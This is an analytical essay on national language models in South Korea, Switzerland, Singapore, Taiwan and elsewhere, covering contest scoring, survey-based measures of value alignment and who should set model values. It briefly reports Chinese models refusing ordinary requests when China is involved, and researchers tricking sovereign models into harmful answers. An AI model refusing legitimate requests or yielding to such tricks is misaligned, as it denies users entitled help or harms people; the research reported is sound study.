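The largest test in the contest comes from Artificial Analysis, a private company that ranks models worldwide on tasks such as coding and reasoning. Motif was well ahead on this test but still lost the contest. In *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*, 서 (2026) reports a warning from Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University that giving such an index too much weight would direct the national budget toward a foreign leaderboard. He suggested a maximum weight of 20–30%, and the ministry's 25 points were already within that range.

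Only the tests run by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a state agency, score what the models say about Korean matters. They covered eight areas: mathematics, general knowledge, long texts, following instructions, the Korean language, reliability, safety and "social safety". Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026) explains that the tests assess safety and reliability in the context of Korean language and culture. Through these tests, a ministry's view of acceptable answers could become a technical requirement, because teams will train for whatever the NIA scores.

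The eight areas must carry different weights, because Upstage had a higher raw total than SK Telecom, 732.4 to 728.7, but received fewer points. The published scores don't include the weights, so they don't show how much safety and social safety count. If all eight areas counted equally, those two together would be worth 3.75 of the 100 points. The accounts of the results also don't explain what social safety covers, so Koreans can't tell from them whether a model loses marks for supporting same-sex marriage, which South Korea doesn't recognise.

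Formally, the experts had the most influence. Three came from industry, five from universities and two from research institutes. They gave up to 10 points for strategy and technology, 10 for achievements and plans, and 15 for wider effects, and checked originality. None of these criteria was about how a model handles disputed questions, though an expert could have raised the issue under wider effects.

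The public panel was new in this round. The ministry drew 200 people at random from about 1,400 volunteers, with quotas for age and sex, and 185 took part. According to *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* (안, 2026), Ryu said their scores had not affected the outcome. This is correct, since Motif would still have come last without the public's 10 points, as it would have without the start-up chiefs' 15. Without either user panel's scores, however, LG would have had 50.1 points and Motif 51.7, and LG would have been eliminated instead.

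The testers may not have decided anything about values, because each gave every model an overall rating from 1 to 5. A rating of 2 could mean that the model was slow, that its website was confusing, or that it had said something offensive about the tester's religion. Motif also complained that the testers may have known which company had made each model and favoured the famous names.

The ministry sets the criteria for each round in consultation with the competing teams. That is fair to the companies, but nobody speaks for the users. In January the ministry published only the winner's total and an average, saying that more detail could harm the other teams. In August it again withheld the scores until Motif asked for them and the other teams agreed. Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon ran LG AI Research before he joined the government, which seems a good reason to publish the scores every time.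 A team can object to its result within a set period, but the announcements describe no such right for citizens.

### What the National Assembly asked about

LG, SK Telecom and Upstage are in the third round, and the ministry expects to pick two finalists in February 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026). The contest may matter less by then. After Anthropic previewed its Mythos model in April 2026, the ministry concluded that its target had become much harder to reach and planned a separate "frontier" programme to begin in March 2027. The Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026) puts the state's investment at 4.7 trillion won, most of it for 10,000 of Nvidia's newest processors.

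The government wants to invest this money in return for shares, so that the public benefits from any profits. Under the contest, the ministry can set conditions and reduce or suspend support, but a company that leaves is free of those conditions. The frontier programme could make the state a part-owner of the developer, which would bring South Korea closer to Abu Dhabi's arrangement. Shares usually carry votes, but the ministry had not settled the structure when it announced the plan, so it isn't known whether these shares would give it any say over the model's behaviour.

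Members of the National Assembly questioned Bae about this at their annual audit of the ministry on 6 October. Park Jeong-ha of the opposition People Power Party said there was no way to check where or how anyone had decided on 4.7 trillion won, and that the project seemed to have fallen from the sky (이, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속…프런티어 AI는 별도 추가"*). Bae replied that the government had discussed it widely and that the contest would continue.

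This is a working forum in Bovens's sense, because Bae had to appear and justify himself, and the Assembly could have cut his budget. On 2 December it approved 29.7 trillion won for the ministry (The Korea Times, *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year*, 2026), almost exactly what the government had requested. In the reported exchanges, members asked about cost, results and strategy, but, as in Singapore's parliament, nobody seems to have asked about the content of the models' answers.

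South Korea's 2027 budget proposal included 250 billion won for "AI for Everyone", a chatbot and agent service that will run on Korean models and have capacity for about 10 million users a day. *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* (서, 2026) reports that the ministry has picked consortia led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT to provide it. As the customer, the ministry could put requirements for the system prompt into the contract, which would change what millions of Koreans read faster than any rule about training from scratch. The budget report mentions no such requirements.

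### A channel that the next government inherits

The October audit illustrates an advantage of ministerial control. Park knew whom to ask, and the minister had to reply in public. Nobody could have summoned the researchers who wrote the Apertus charter like that. Lee also campaigned on building Korean AI. South Korean presidents serve only one term, but voters can punish his party if the spending produces nothing. If TAIDE named Xi Jinping as Taiwan's leader, Taiwan's legislators would know which minister had approved its release.

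But these powers pass to whoever wins the next election. In Taiwan, a government that wanted warmer relations with Beijing could keep the phrase "Taiwanese culture and values" and change the texts, and the model might then describe Taiwanese people as Chinese without the government censoring anything. In South Korea, only 3.2 points separated the last team to survive the second round from the team that was eliminated, so adding a five-point test of national outlook could change which teams survive. The addition would look routine, because the ministry already revises its criteria every six months to keep up with the technology. Companies with some 40 billion won of processor time at stake would train their models for the test in advance.

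The phone company KT has shown what such a test might contain, though its own test is not part of the contest. Asia Business Daily's *KT Unveils Korea-Specific AI Benchmark Covering Rental Fraud and Dokdo Dispute* describes a safety test that KT built with Korea University, whose subjects include Dokdo, a group of islets that South Korea controls and Japan claims. Whoever writes an item about Dokdo has to decide whether a reply that sets out both countries' claims is safe.

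Both countries have had similar disputes over history textbooks. In 2015 South Korea's government decided to replace the competing history textbooks in secondary schools with a single state-written one, and the next president scrapped the plan in 2017. Taiwan's government revised its history guidelines in a way that critics considered too centred on China. Students occupied the education ministry's forecourt in 2015, and a new government withdrew the changes the following year. The protesters could quote the sentences they objected to, but with a language model they would first have to discover that its answers had changed, and they would need the NIA's test items or TAIDE's list of sources to work out why. They could at least compare it with the older open-weight versions.

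## Whether national models answer as their citizens would

Most of these projects promise a model that reflects the values of a country or region. A fairly standard way to check this is to give the model an opinion survey and compare its answers with people's, but researchers have mostly done so with American and Chinese models. Tests that include national models more often check what a model knows about a country than whether it agrees with the people who live there. The results so far give little support to the idea that a model built in a country will share the opinions of that country's citizens.

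### From survey answers to a score

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) set out the method in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. They collected 2,556 multiple-choice questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. For each question, they measured how similar the probabilities the model gave to the options were to the shares of a country's respondents who chose them. They then averaged the similarity over all the questions.

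If $P$ is the country's spread of answers, $Q$ is the model's, and $M$ is the midpoint between them, the similarity on one question is

$$1-\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D(P,M)+\tfrac{1}{2}D(Q,M)}, \qquad D(P,M)=\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i}$$

Statisticians call the square root the Jensen-Shannon distance. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) points out that, unlike $D$, this distance is the same whichever spread one starts from and always lies between 0 and 1. $D$ is the same kind of penalty that AI Singapore used to train SEA-LION towards its teacher model.

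Suppose 60% of a country's residents say that two men should be able to marry, 30% say they should not, and 10% don't know, while a model gives those options 50%, 40% and 10%. The midpoint is 55%, 35% and 10%, and $D$ is about 0.0086 for the country and 0.0083 for the model. The square root of their average is about 0.09, so the similarity is about 0.91. Other models would score as follows.

| Model's answers (yes / no / don't know) | Similarity to 60/30/10 |
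|---|---|
| 50 / 40 / 10 | 0.91 |
| 33 / 33 / 33 | 0.72 |
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 0.51 |
| 10 / 30 / 60 | 0.47 |

A model that spreads its answers evenly scores much better than one that always sides with the majority, even though it has learned nothing about the country. A score of 0.7 is therefore impressive only if guessing would have scored much lower. The score also depends on the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms the last model would score 0.55, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

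The measure also rewards behaviour that few people would want from a chatbot. A model with a perfect score would tell six users in ten that two men should be able to marry and three in ten that they should not, more or less at random. A reply that sets out both sides, as a model following the Apertus charter often would, matches none of the answer options. Researchers can avoid this problem by reading the probabilities the model assigns to the option letters, but they may then be measuring a leaning that users never see.

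### Knowing a country and agreeing with it

A typical recent comparison, *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), put 101 World Values Survey questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. The broadest comparison of national models is still *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, which covered ten models and six languages. The researchers used 100 to 227 questions per language, mostly from naturalisation tests, school exams and civil service exams. They counted Alibaba's Qwen and France's Mistral as sovereign models.

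| Language of the test | Home model | Its score | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen2-72B | 85.3% | 81.7% |
| French | Mistral-123B | 95.2% | 98.1% |
| Korean | HyperCLOVA X | 71.7% | 87.6% |
| Thai | Typhoon-Llama3-8B | 45.8% | 72.7% |

AI Sweden's Nordic version of Llama 3 also did far worse than GPT-4o on questions about Norway. These gaps are partly due to size, since the Thai and Nordic models have only 8 billion parameters. But Qwen2-7B, which is smaller, did about as well as the small national models in those models' own languages. The researchers also tried to trick the models into giving harmful answers, and concluded that developers of sovereign models had often failed to meet even basic safety standards.

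One of the Korean questions asks which holiday was not among the four main ones of the Joseon dynasty. It tests historical knowledge, which a Korean with typical opinions about marriage may lack and a foreign historian who doesn't share those opinions may have. *SEA-NLI* (2026), one of the culture tests that AI Singapore now uses, also tests knowledge rather than opinions. On its standard questions, a SEA-LION model built on Qwen scored 89.0 out of 100 in the regional languages and 88.8 in English, and one built on Gemma scored 87.5 and 86.7, so neither the base model nor the language made much difference to the score.

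Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, come closest to testing whether national models answer as their citizens would. They recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, with at least 150 from each. Participants filled in two standard values questionnaires and wrote answers to questions about topics such as family duties and work. Yao and colleagues compared these with the answers of various models, including SEA-LION 4.5, LG's EXAONE 4.5 and SK Telecom's A.X 4.0. The models' default answers matched the communities' poorly. Both general and regional models matched better when told to answer as a person of a given country, age and sex. Even then, a random subset of the participants matched their whole community considerably better than the models did.

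*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested the United Arab Emirates' Falcon 3 with questions from a large American election survey. On a scale where the average strong Democrat scored −3.06 in 2022, the chat versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 all scored around −2.75. A model that belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi thus answers questions about American politics much as a committed Democrat would. In 2023 Falcon's developer, TII, trained its chat models on conversations written by other companies' models, which could explain the result if it still does so. The study compared Falcon only with Americans, so it doesn't show how far the model is from Emirati opinion, which would be hard to poll under the country's speech laws.

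### Apertus and the Swiss ballot

Apertus would be easy to test in this way, but neither of its two technical reports lists a comparison with Swiss opinion or a test of political bias among its evaluations. The first report, by Hernández-Cano and colleagues, covers knowledge, translation, memorisation and safety. The second, which EPFL and its partners published in October 2026, describes version 1.5 and adds a score for how well the models follow the charter.

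The charter score rose by 22.5 points for the smaller model and 21.3 for the larger one during a stage of training that did not use the charter. That stage rewarded generally good answers, and its final part rewarded only helpfulness. This suggests that the score mostly measures whether an answer is good by anyone's standards, which is consistent with the survey in which Swiss residents approved of nearly everything in the charter.

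The team introduced the charter itself afterwards. Apertus answered 8,354 English prompts about safety, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B wrote comments on how each answer could follow the charter more closely. The team then trained Apertus to match, without the comments, the probabilities it gave with them. They had also tried using Apertus's own comments. Apertus then followed the charter better, with a win rate of 73.2% against 67.4% with Qwen's comments, but its mathematics performance fell by about 3%, so they chose Qwen.

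Only the smaller of the two released Apertus 1.5 models had its own charter stage. The team left the stage out of the 70-billion-parameter version because it seemed to make the model worse at mathematics, and later traced the problem to a mismatched tokenizer setting. The omission is awkward for a project that lists "open values" among its principles.

Journalists have also looked at Apertus, though they have not studied its opinions systematically. For Swissinfo's *Fact and fiction about the Swiss AI model Apertus*, reporters tried the first version and found that it wrote clumsy Italian and got the Romansh word for "grandfather" wrong. Schlag told them that apart from the charter and the data in Swiss German and Romansh, the model has "nothing else specifically Swiss". If he is right, there is little reason to expect Swiss opinions from it.

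*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) already provides a suitable test. Barmettler gave 66 models the questionnaire from Smartvote, a website that matches Swiss voters with candidates, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. All 66 fell in a narrow area left of the parliament's centre. He then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026 and told them to vote. One refused almost every time in the main test. Most of the other eight agreed more with Die Mitte, a centrist party, than with any other party, and a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted.

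Grok voted no on 94% of the proposals and Mistral on 83%, each at about the same rate for progressive and conservative proposals. GPT-5.4 matched the result of 98% of the votes. It may have reproduced some results from its training data, although models whose release dates Barmettler knew did not do significantly worse on votes held after their release.

Neither test included a Swiss model. The Swiss model Apertus would be worth adding because its charter's gradualism might well make it another model that usually answers no. But Barmettler's comparison with referendum results is cruder than the survey measure. In September 2021, 64% of Swiss voters approved same-sex marriage. A model that always said yes would match that result, yet its similarity to the voters' 64–36 split would be only 0.54.

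### What survives retraining

SEA-LION, TAIDE and AI Sweden's later models all began with weights that foreign companies had trained. Whether they inherited foreign opinions depends partly on whether those weights came from a pretrained model or a chat model, because the opinions seem to appear late in training. The pretrained versions of Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5 were close to the American political centre, and only the chat versions moved left. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) reports something similar for attitudes to China. In the six model families where the test of the pretrained version worked, only that version was close to neutral.

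A developer who starts from a pretrained model probably inherits fewer opinions than one who starts from a chat model. AI Singapore reduced this advantage when it merged Meta's and NVIDIA's chat models back into SEA-LION. A model in the middle of American politics is also not quite neutral in Malaysia or Thailand, where the political middle is different.

A base model's country of origin is a poor guide to its moral values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people in both countries, and all twenty models answered more like the Americans. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, were the furthest from China's scores on a standard set of cultural dimensions. Fears that a Chinese base model will spread Chinese family values therefore seem misplaced.

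*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) describes experiments with requests that differed only in the country involved. Chinese models refused far more often when that country was China than when it was another country or an invented one. They were especially likely to refuse to help people organise, even peacefully and in support of the government. A SEA-LION version built on Qwen could therefore give quite liberal answers about marriage and still evade questions about a protest in Beijing.

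*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* argues that restrictions in a model's weights carry over to every copy and every retrained version, while filters on a company's own service do not. This is surely right about copies but less certain for retrained versions, because even trivial training can change a model's opinions. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B to prefer certain American sports teams. The original model almost always rated its support for gay marriage at 9 out of 9. Both retrained versions, one for coastal teams and one for southern teams, occasionally rated it at 1. A national developer might accidentally change a model's view of marriage while teaching it something unrelated.

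To measure inheritance directly, researchers would have to put the same questions to a base model, its national derivative and the country's residents. If support for same-sex marriage were 90% in the base model, 80% in the derivative and 40% among residents, retraining would have closed a fifth of the gap between the base model and the residents. The tests in *SEA-LION-v4.8* can't provide this figure because they cover language, knowledge, cultural understanding and safety. They include a harder version of the Filipino culture test, in which the model has to write its own answer instead of picking one.

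Training in a national language seems to improve fluency much more reliably than it changes values. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* cites earlier work in which models trained only on Arabic still showed Western biases and extra Korean text did not reliably improve a model's knowledge of Korean culture. One likely reason is that developers take their example answers from American models and translate them, as several of these projects have done.

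Prompting a model in a different language has a similarly weak effect. Chinese prompts only slightly reduced the American leaning of the twenty models. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found mostly secular and individualistic answers in every language it tested, although some models became more traditional in Hindi. These results are mainly for general models, so a very large national corpus could still have a stronger effect. GPT-SW3, which was trained on a large amount of text from the forum Flashback, would have been a good candidate for testing this.

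### When the wording changes the answer

All these results depend on survey questions, and a model's reply to a survey question can be fickle. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave twelve models ten survey questions under 30 different instructions, some neutral, some friendly and some combative. They also repeated a neutral version ten times to see how much the answers varied by chance. For each model and question they calculated

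$$\frac{\text{variation by chance} + \text{variation by wording}}{\text{variation between models}}$$

The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 pairs that Nguyen and Ahmad could score. A change of tone alone moved one Mistral model 2.4 units on a map of world cultures, about as far apart as some countries are. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer whether homosexuality or abortion can be justified, however they worded the instruction, so it could not be placed on the map.

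This is a serious problem for ranking models, but less so for comparing them with citizens. The ratio's denominator is the variation between models. If twelve models all give roughly the same liberal answer, that variation is small and the ratio is large, even when every model is far from the opinion of, say, Indonesians. The large ratio then shows that the models are hard to tell apart.

Evidence also suggests that the direction of a difference is steadier than its size. In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) collected 288,000 answers from JEV, a model that picks options instead of writing text. They told it to answer as various Saudis and Americans and phrased the task in eight ways. The difference between the two nationalities had the same direction in all eight, though it was smaller in Arabic. Barmettler cites another study in which the choice of model explained over 90%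 of the variation in political answers and the phrasing under 2%. It seems fair to believe a finding that a model is closer to Americans than to Chinese people, but to ignore a difference between 0.71 and 0.68.

Countries with several languages pose a more practical difficulty. In Barmettler's referendums, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh 98% of the time, while Mistral did so only half the time. Mistral voted yes on 17% of the proposals in German and 82% in Romansh, although it refused to answer many of the Romansh questions. A single score for Switzerland would hide that speakers of different national languages were getting opposite advice.

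The surveys are also an imperfect guide to the choices people make. Yao and colleagues used participants' answers to a general questionnaire to predict which values they would put first in concrete situations, and the predictions were right about 53% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A model could match a country's answers about the importance of tradition and still give advice about an elderly parent that most people there would find cold. Concrete questions, such as referendum proposals, are probably a better test of how a model will answer users.

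### Whom the average leaves out

Durmus and colleagues acknowledged that a national average hides disagreement within the country. The effect can be large. If 90% of a country belongs to a majority that supports a law by 90 to 10, and the other 10% belongs to a minority that opposes it by 90 to 10, the national split is 82 to 18. A model that reproduces this split exactly scores a perfect 1 for the country but 0.35 for the minority.

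Demographic groups within a culture often differ in their answers. In the study by Yao and colleagues, the average gap between such groups was 0.306 on one questionnaire, nearly as large as the 0.354 gap between cultures. The models generally matched adults under 45 better than older adults, and in Singapore they matched the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities better than smaller ones such as Eurasians.

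*Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) compared five general models with Pew surveys from twelve Asian countries and territories, including Singapore, Taiwan and South Korea. The models matched public opinion reasonably well on broad social issues but misrepresented religious views, especially those of minorities. They also tended to rate negative statements about Sunni and Shia Muslims as more plausible than positive ones. Using local languages and giving the models information about the respondent helped somewhat. AI Singapore and the TAIDE team have since built models on one of the five, Google's Gemma 3, so they had good reason to check whether their own models had the same problem.

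Trying harder to match a country's average answers may make a model's answers even less varied. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) tested models against World Values Survey answers from 80 people per country and found a trade-off between matching a country and preserving the variety of its answers. A developer who reports only how closely a model matches a country has an incentive to sacrifice that variety.

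The obvious remedy, which the formula allows, is to calculate the score separately for each group and publish the lowest one as well as the average. But surveys often include too few members of small minorities to give reliable figures, and someone has to decide which groups to include. Most people would choose Sweden's official minorities but probably not the users of Flashback.

Even a high score for every group would not make a model's developer answerable to anyone. A foreign company could train a chatbot on the latest survey of Swiss residents, score 0.95, and change the model the next month without explaining the change to any Swiss institution. It could also train only on the published questions and ignore everything else, as South Korea's teams can train for the ministry's tests.

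A public body may also have good reasons to depart from majority opinion. In a 2018 referendum, Taiwan's voters backed defining marriage as between a man and a woman, although the constitutional court had already ruled that same-sex couples must be able to marry. A model that followed the voters would have represented majority opinion but contradicted the court. Its developers would have needed a reason other than the similarity score to justify either choice.

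The score can still help people who demand explanations. The Singaporean government's reply to He Ting Ru's question about SEA-LION contained no metrics. AI Singapore could publish how similar the model's answers are to those of Singaporeans in each main ethnic and religious group, along with the questions and the range of results under different wordings. If one group's figure were much lower than the others, an MP could then ask why.

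## The cases compared, and who should decide

Whether anyone is accountable for a model's values depends on who funds the project and makes appointments, who writes the value choices, who approves them, who can inspect them and who can force a change. A dash in the table means that a project seems to have published nothing on that question.

| Project | Pays and appoints | Writes the value choices | Approves them | Can inspect them | Can force a change |
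|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Switzerland) | Federal institutes, mostly with federal money | The researchers, in a charter that a Chinese model applies | — | Anyone, down to the training data | The institutes, and whoever allocates computing time |
| GPT-SW3 (Sweden) | A state agency and a private foundation | AI Sweden's engineers, by choosing data | — | Anyone, but only the weights and filtering code | Lindholmen Science Park, AI Sweden's host |
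| SEA-LION (Singapore) | The National Research Foundation | AI Singapore's engineers and annotators | — | Anyone, but mostly the weights | The government, and Parliament through the budget |
| OpenEuroLLM (EU) | The European Commission and national agencies | The partners, who have not yet released a chat model | — | Anyone, down to most of the training data | The Commission, if partners break the grant terms |
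| Falcon (UAE) | The government of Abu Dhabi | TII's engineers | — | Anyone, but only the weights and a sample of the data | The crown prince |
| TAIDE (Taiwan) | The science council | The developers, by choosing licensed texts | The science council, before release | Anyone, but only the weights | The council, and the legislature through the budget |
| Contest models (South Korea) | The science ministry and the companies | The companies, and a state agency through its tests | The ministry, by scoring each round | Anyone, but only the weights | The ministry, and the National Assembly through the budget |

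Technical staff write most of the value choices in all seven projects. The approval column has only two entries, the fewest of any column. Taiwan's science council consents to a release and South Korea's ministry scores a whole model, but there is no public sign that either has approved a particular answer or principle. Projects marked with a dash may still have an approval process that isn't public. Abu Dhabi's rulers could review Falcon in private, and OpenEuroLLM's partners may have agreed on voting rules without publishing them.

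The projects differ most in who can force a change. Legislators in Singapore, Taiwan and South Korea can question a minister and cut a budget, while in Abu Dhabi one man and his father decide. But the models that are easiest to inspect are not the easiest for outsiders to change. Apertus has a published charter, but no outside body has the job of reading it. Legislators in Singapore and Seoul do have the job of questioning ministers, and they asked about money and progress. Any change can apply only to the next version or the official service, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

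### Those who pay

The public pays for a national model and has to live with its answers, so it seems natural that the public should decide the model's values. Sanders, a data scientist, and Schneier, a security technologist, make a version of this argument in *Rewiring Democracy Now* (2026) for "public AI", which developers build in the public interest and adapt to public demands. They consider Apertus the most advanced example so far, but point out that it is deliberately kept largely independent of Swiss political institutions, because its scientists didn't want to add the complexity of political input or give up decisions about their own project. People expect electricity and water utilities to have more oversight than this.

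Sanders and Schneier also estimate the cost. Schlag told them that the final training run took 6 million processor hours, and the whole project perhaps 10 million. (Running all 4,096 processors for three months would have taken almost 9 million hours, so presumably they didn't all run throughout.) At commercial prices of $6–10 an hour, the computing would have cost $36–100 million, or roughly $4–11 for each Swiss resident. About 20 researchers worked mainly on Apertus for six months, and some 80 others helped.

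Paying for something is a fairly weak reason to control its details, though. Taxpayers fund hospitals without voting on treatments. Being affected is a better reason, but it would give a say to a different group of people. More than a quarter of Switzerland's residents are foreign citizens, who pay taxes and may use a public chatbot but can't vote in federal elections. The mismatch is far larger for SEA-LION, because Singaporeans pay for it and most of the people whose customs it should reflect live elsewhere.

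A majority can also vote to treat a minority badly. In 2009, 57.5% of Swiss voters approved a ban on building minarets. If the government had put a chatbot charter to a vote that autumn, a clause about "foreign" religious customs might well have passed. Any charter that citizens adopt therefore needs some rights that a simple majority can't remove, and somebody other than the majority to interpret them.

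Citizens did not choose the model's values in any of the seven projects in the table. They came closest in South Korea, where 185 members of the public gave each model one overall rating, and in Switzerland, where residents approved of a finished charter in a survey. The projects therefore can't show what a model with values chosen by citizens would be like. The best available evidence comes from an assembly that EPFL, one of the makers of Apertus, held for a different purpose.

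### What forty citizens asked for

In November 2025 the EPFL AI Center and the University of Geneva gathered 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland for four days to discuss AI. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Federal Statistical Office first drew 7,000 addresses at random. Of the people contacted, 734 (about 10%) filled in a questionnaire, and 177 of those were willing and able to give up two weekends. The organisers then held a weighted lottery, adjusting each volunteer's chance of selection so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and political position.

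The weighting helped, but the lottery could only select from people who had volunteered. Graduates made up 44.0% of the respondents, 49.2% of the volunteers and 37.5% of the final group. People who placed themselves clearly on the right made up 11.2% of the respondents but only 6.8% of the volunteers, and the lottery raised their share to 8.1%, or three people.

The participants heard from experts and from two members of the national parliament, a centrist and a Green. Neither belonged to the Swiss People's Party, the largest in parliament. The participants reduced eight groups of issues to five, then wrote 20 proposals and voted where they disagreed. They asked for a new federal office for AI, which would set a strategy that respects human rights and "Swiss values". They also wanted commissions, audits and further citizens' assemblies to monitor whether the strategy was working, and an independent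 body to check whether people follow ethical rules for AI.

Apertus appears once in the 20 proposals, as an example of what the government should pay for in a request for lasting research funding. This gives the team a good argument for more money. The assembly met two months after the first release and eight months before version 1.5, so it could have influenced the later version. But the final report never mentions the Apertus charter, and nothing in its account of the four days suggests that anyone showed the charter to the participants. *Unlocking new insights in Digital Heritage*, a set of slides from August 2026 (Lavrovsky, 2026), still described a charter that AI models apply "without any direct human feedback". The assembly therefore had no visible effect on how Apertus answers questions.

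EPFL hosted the assembly, and one of its professors, Marcel Salathé, gave the opening talk, which covered open models and Swiss initiatives. The participants later recommended funding for EPFL, ETH Zurich and Apertus. They may have reached this view on their own. In an exit survey they rated the neutrality of EPFL's team at 9.8 out of 11, and an outside association, Demoscan, designed the process. Still, the recommendation would be more convincing if an institution with nothing to gain had organised the event.

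The participants' idea of Swiss values also differed from the charter's. Their examples were neutrality, humanitarianism, democracy, peace and diplomacy, while the most distinctive part of the charter favours consensus, local decisions and gradual change. If asked whether Switzerland should take in more refugees, a model that put humanitarianism first would lean towards yes, while one that put gradual change first might suggest a small increase. The participants' list is only weak evidence, because it ended in "etc." and described the job of a government office, but it suggests that a different group of Swiss people would have written a different charter. The participants agreed with the researchers on other points, for example that AI should leave decisions to people.

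A similar group could debate a two-page charter in four days. Salathé would like to extend the process to all of Switzerland's language regions, according to the EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*. The next assembly could consider the charter's contested clauses, along with alternatives and examples of the answers each version produces.

Citizens could also contribute by supplying training material. Wildemann and Ambach (2026), in *Trust by Context, Not by Design*, built a chatbot on Apertus that answered questions about upcoming Swiss ballot initiatives. They then asked 205 participants to donate their anonymised conversations for training an open model, and 91.7% agreed. Some participants saw a simple label explaining where the data would go, some could set limits on its use, some had both, and some had neither. Neither feature detectably changed the donation rate, partly because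 so many people agreed anyway. Those who could set limits did so, which suggests that they were willing to help, but not unconditionally.

Wildemann and Ambach think that donors would help define what "good" means for an AI model. That seems too optimistic for Apertus currently. A donated conversation shows what people ask about a ballot initiative, but the charter and the judge model still determine which answers training rewards. Wildemann and Ambach also cite earlier research that gave people more power by letting community members of a food-delivery non-profit decide together what its matching algorithm should prioritise. They warn that a complicated interface will mostly attract well-educated users, so the data would mainly reflect their views.

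### Ministers, elections and courts

Voters can remove a minister, but nobody can punish the 40 volunteers in a citizens' assembly for a bad charter after the assembly disbands. This is the best reason to let elected governments decide, and people in French-speaking Switzerland seem to find it fairly persuasive. When EPFL AI Center's survey asked who should have the main responsibility for governing AI, 31% chose the Swiss government, 17% independent oversight bodies and 6% technology companies. Another 27% didn't know. EPFL's citizens' assembly also wanted a federal office, which would give much of the job back to the state.

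Elections are a blunt way to correct a chatbot, because a Korean voter has one vote to judge a government's record on housing, defence and everything else, and a model's answers about marriage will hardly ever decide it. Parliamentary questions are more precise, but members have to think of asking them. Ministerial powers also pass to the next government, which may use them very differently, as the textbook disputes in Taiwan and South Korea showed.

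Ministers also have a personal interest in some of the answers. If the housing minister's colleagues write a national model's system prompt, they can influence what it says when someone asks whether the government has handled the housing shortage well. In a democracy, a court or a newspaper can correct for this, at least if somebody notices. Abu Dhabi has a version of the ministerial model without elections. Its rulers have all the control a minister could want, and the public has no way to remove them.

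People can also sue governments, and sometimes they win. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch state from using SyRI, a system that combined personal data to look for possible welfare fraud, because the law behind it violated the right to private life. Unlike the campaigners in that case, someone who dislikes a chatbot's opinion on same-sex marriage has no law to challenge and no identifiable intrusion to complain about. Most courts would probably ask what right the answer had infringed, and would not treat it as an official decision. But if a government office used the model to decide on the person's residence permit, a court could review that decision.

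Ministries therefore have a strong claim to decide which public offices use a model, for what tasks and with what safeguards, but a much weaker claim to write the model's answers on political questions.

### Keeping politicians out

The main argument for leaving values to engineers and universities is that a government that controls a chatbot used by millions will be tempted to use it for propaganda, and a tenured professor can refuse an order that a civil servant has to follow. The EPFL AI Center's survey offers some support. Of the respondents, 57% had high trust in universities and research institutes to develop and use AI responsibly, and 9% had low trust or none. The figures for the Swiss authorities were 42% and 16%. Only 10% had high trust in technology companies such as Google and OpenAI.

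The difference between universities and authorities is too large to be chance, but nine out of ten people who got the letter didn't answer, and those who answer a questionnaire from two universities probably like universities more than most people do. The question was also about responsible development, and someone can trust EPFL to handle data properly without wanting its computer scientists to decide whether a chatbot should favour gradual change. The published answers on who should govern AI don't include universities.

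The seven projects don't really test whether distance from politics prevents propaganda. Nobody has found propaganda in Apertus or GPT-SW3, which had the most distance, but nobody has documented any in SEA-LION or TAIDE either, and no one seems to have properly tested Falcon. Distance would matter most when a government tried to interfere, and there is no public evidence that one tried in any of the seven cases.

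That distance also depends on laws that a parliament can change, and a government willing to take over a broadcaster may also take over a university. In 2021 Hungary moved most of its public universities to trusts, and government politicians sat on many of the boards. The Commission barred some of these trusts from the OpenEuroLLM call.

Researchers also have their own incentives. Schlag told Sanders and Schneier that looking after a model for civic use involves many tasks that don't lead to publications or help anyone get tenure. Consulting the public about a charter is that kind of task. The team also has more ways to involve companies than citizens. Schlag's slides list a membership and long-term partnerships with research funding or donation plans for firms, but nothing equivalent for a patients' group or a trade union. There is no sign that any company has influenced the charter, but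 companies get more regular contact with the people who wrote it.

Engineers do have the advantage of knowing what their choices do to the model, and anyone proposing another arrangement has to take that seriously. They also can't avoid making value choices, whoever writes the principles. The Apertus team left the separate charter stage out of the larger version 1.5 model because it seemed to make the model worse at mathematics. The engineers could have made the same decision even if an assembly, a minister or the whole electorate had written that charter. Whoever approves the principles would therefore also have to see the training results and have a say in such trade-offs.

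### The public-broadcaster model

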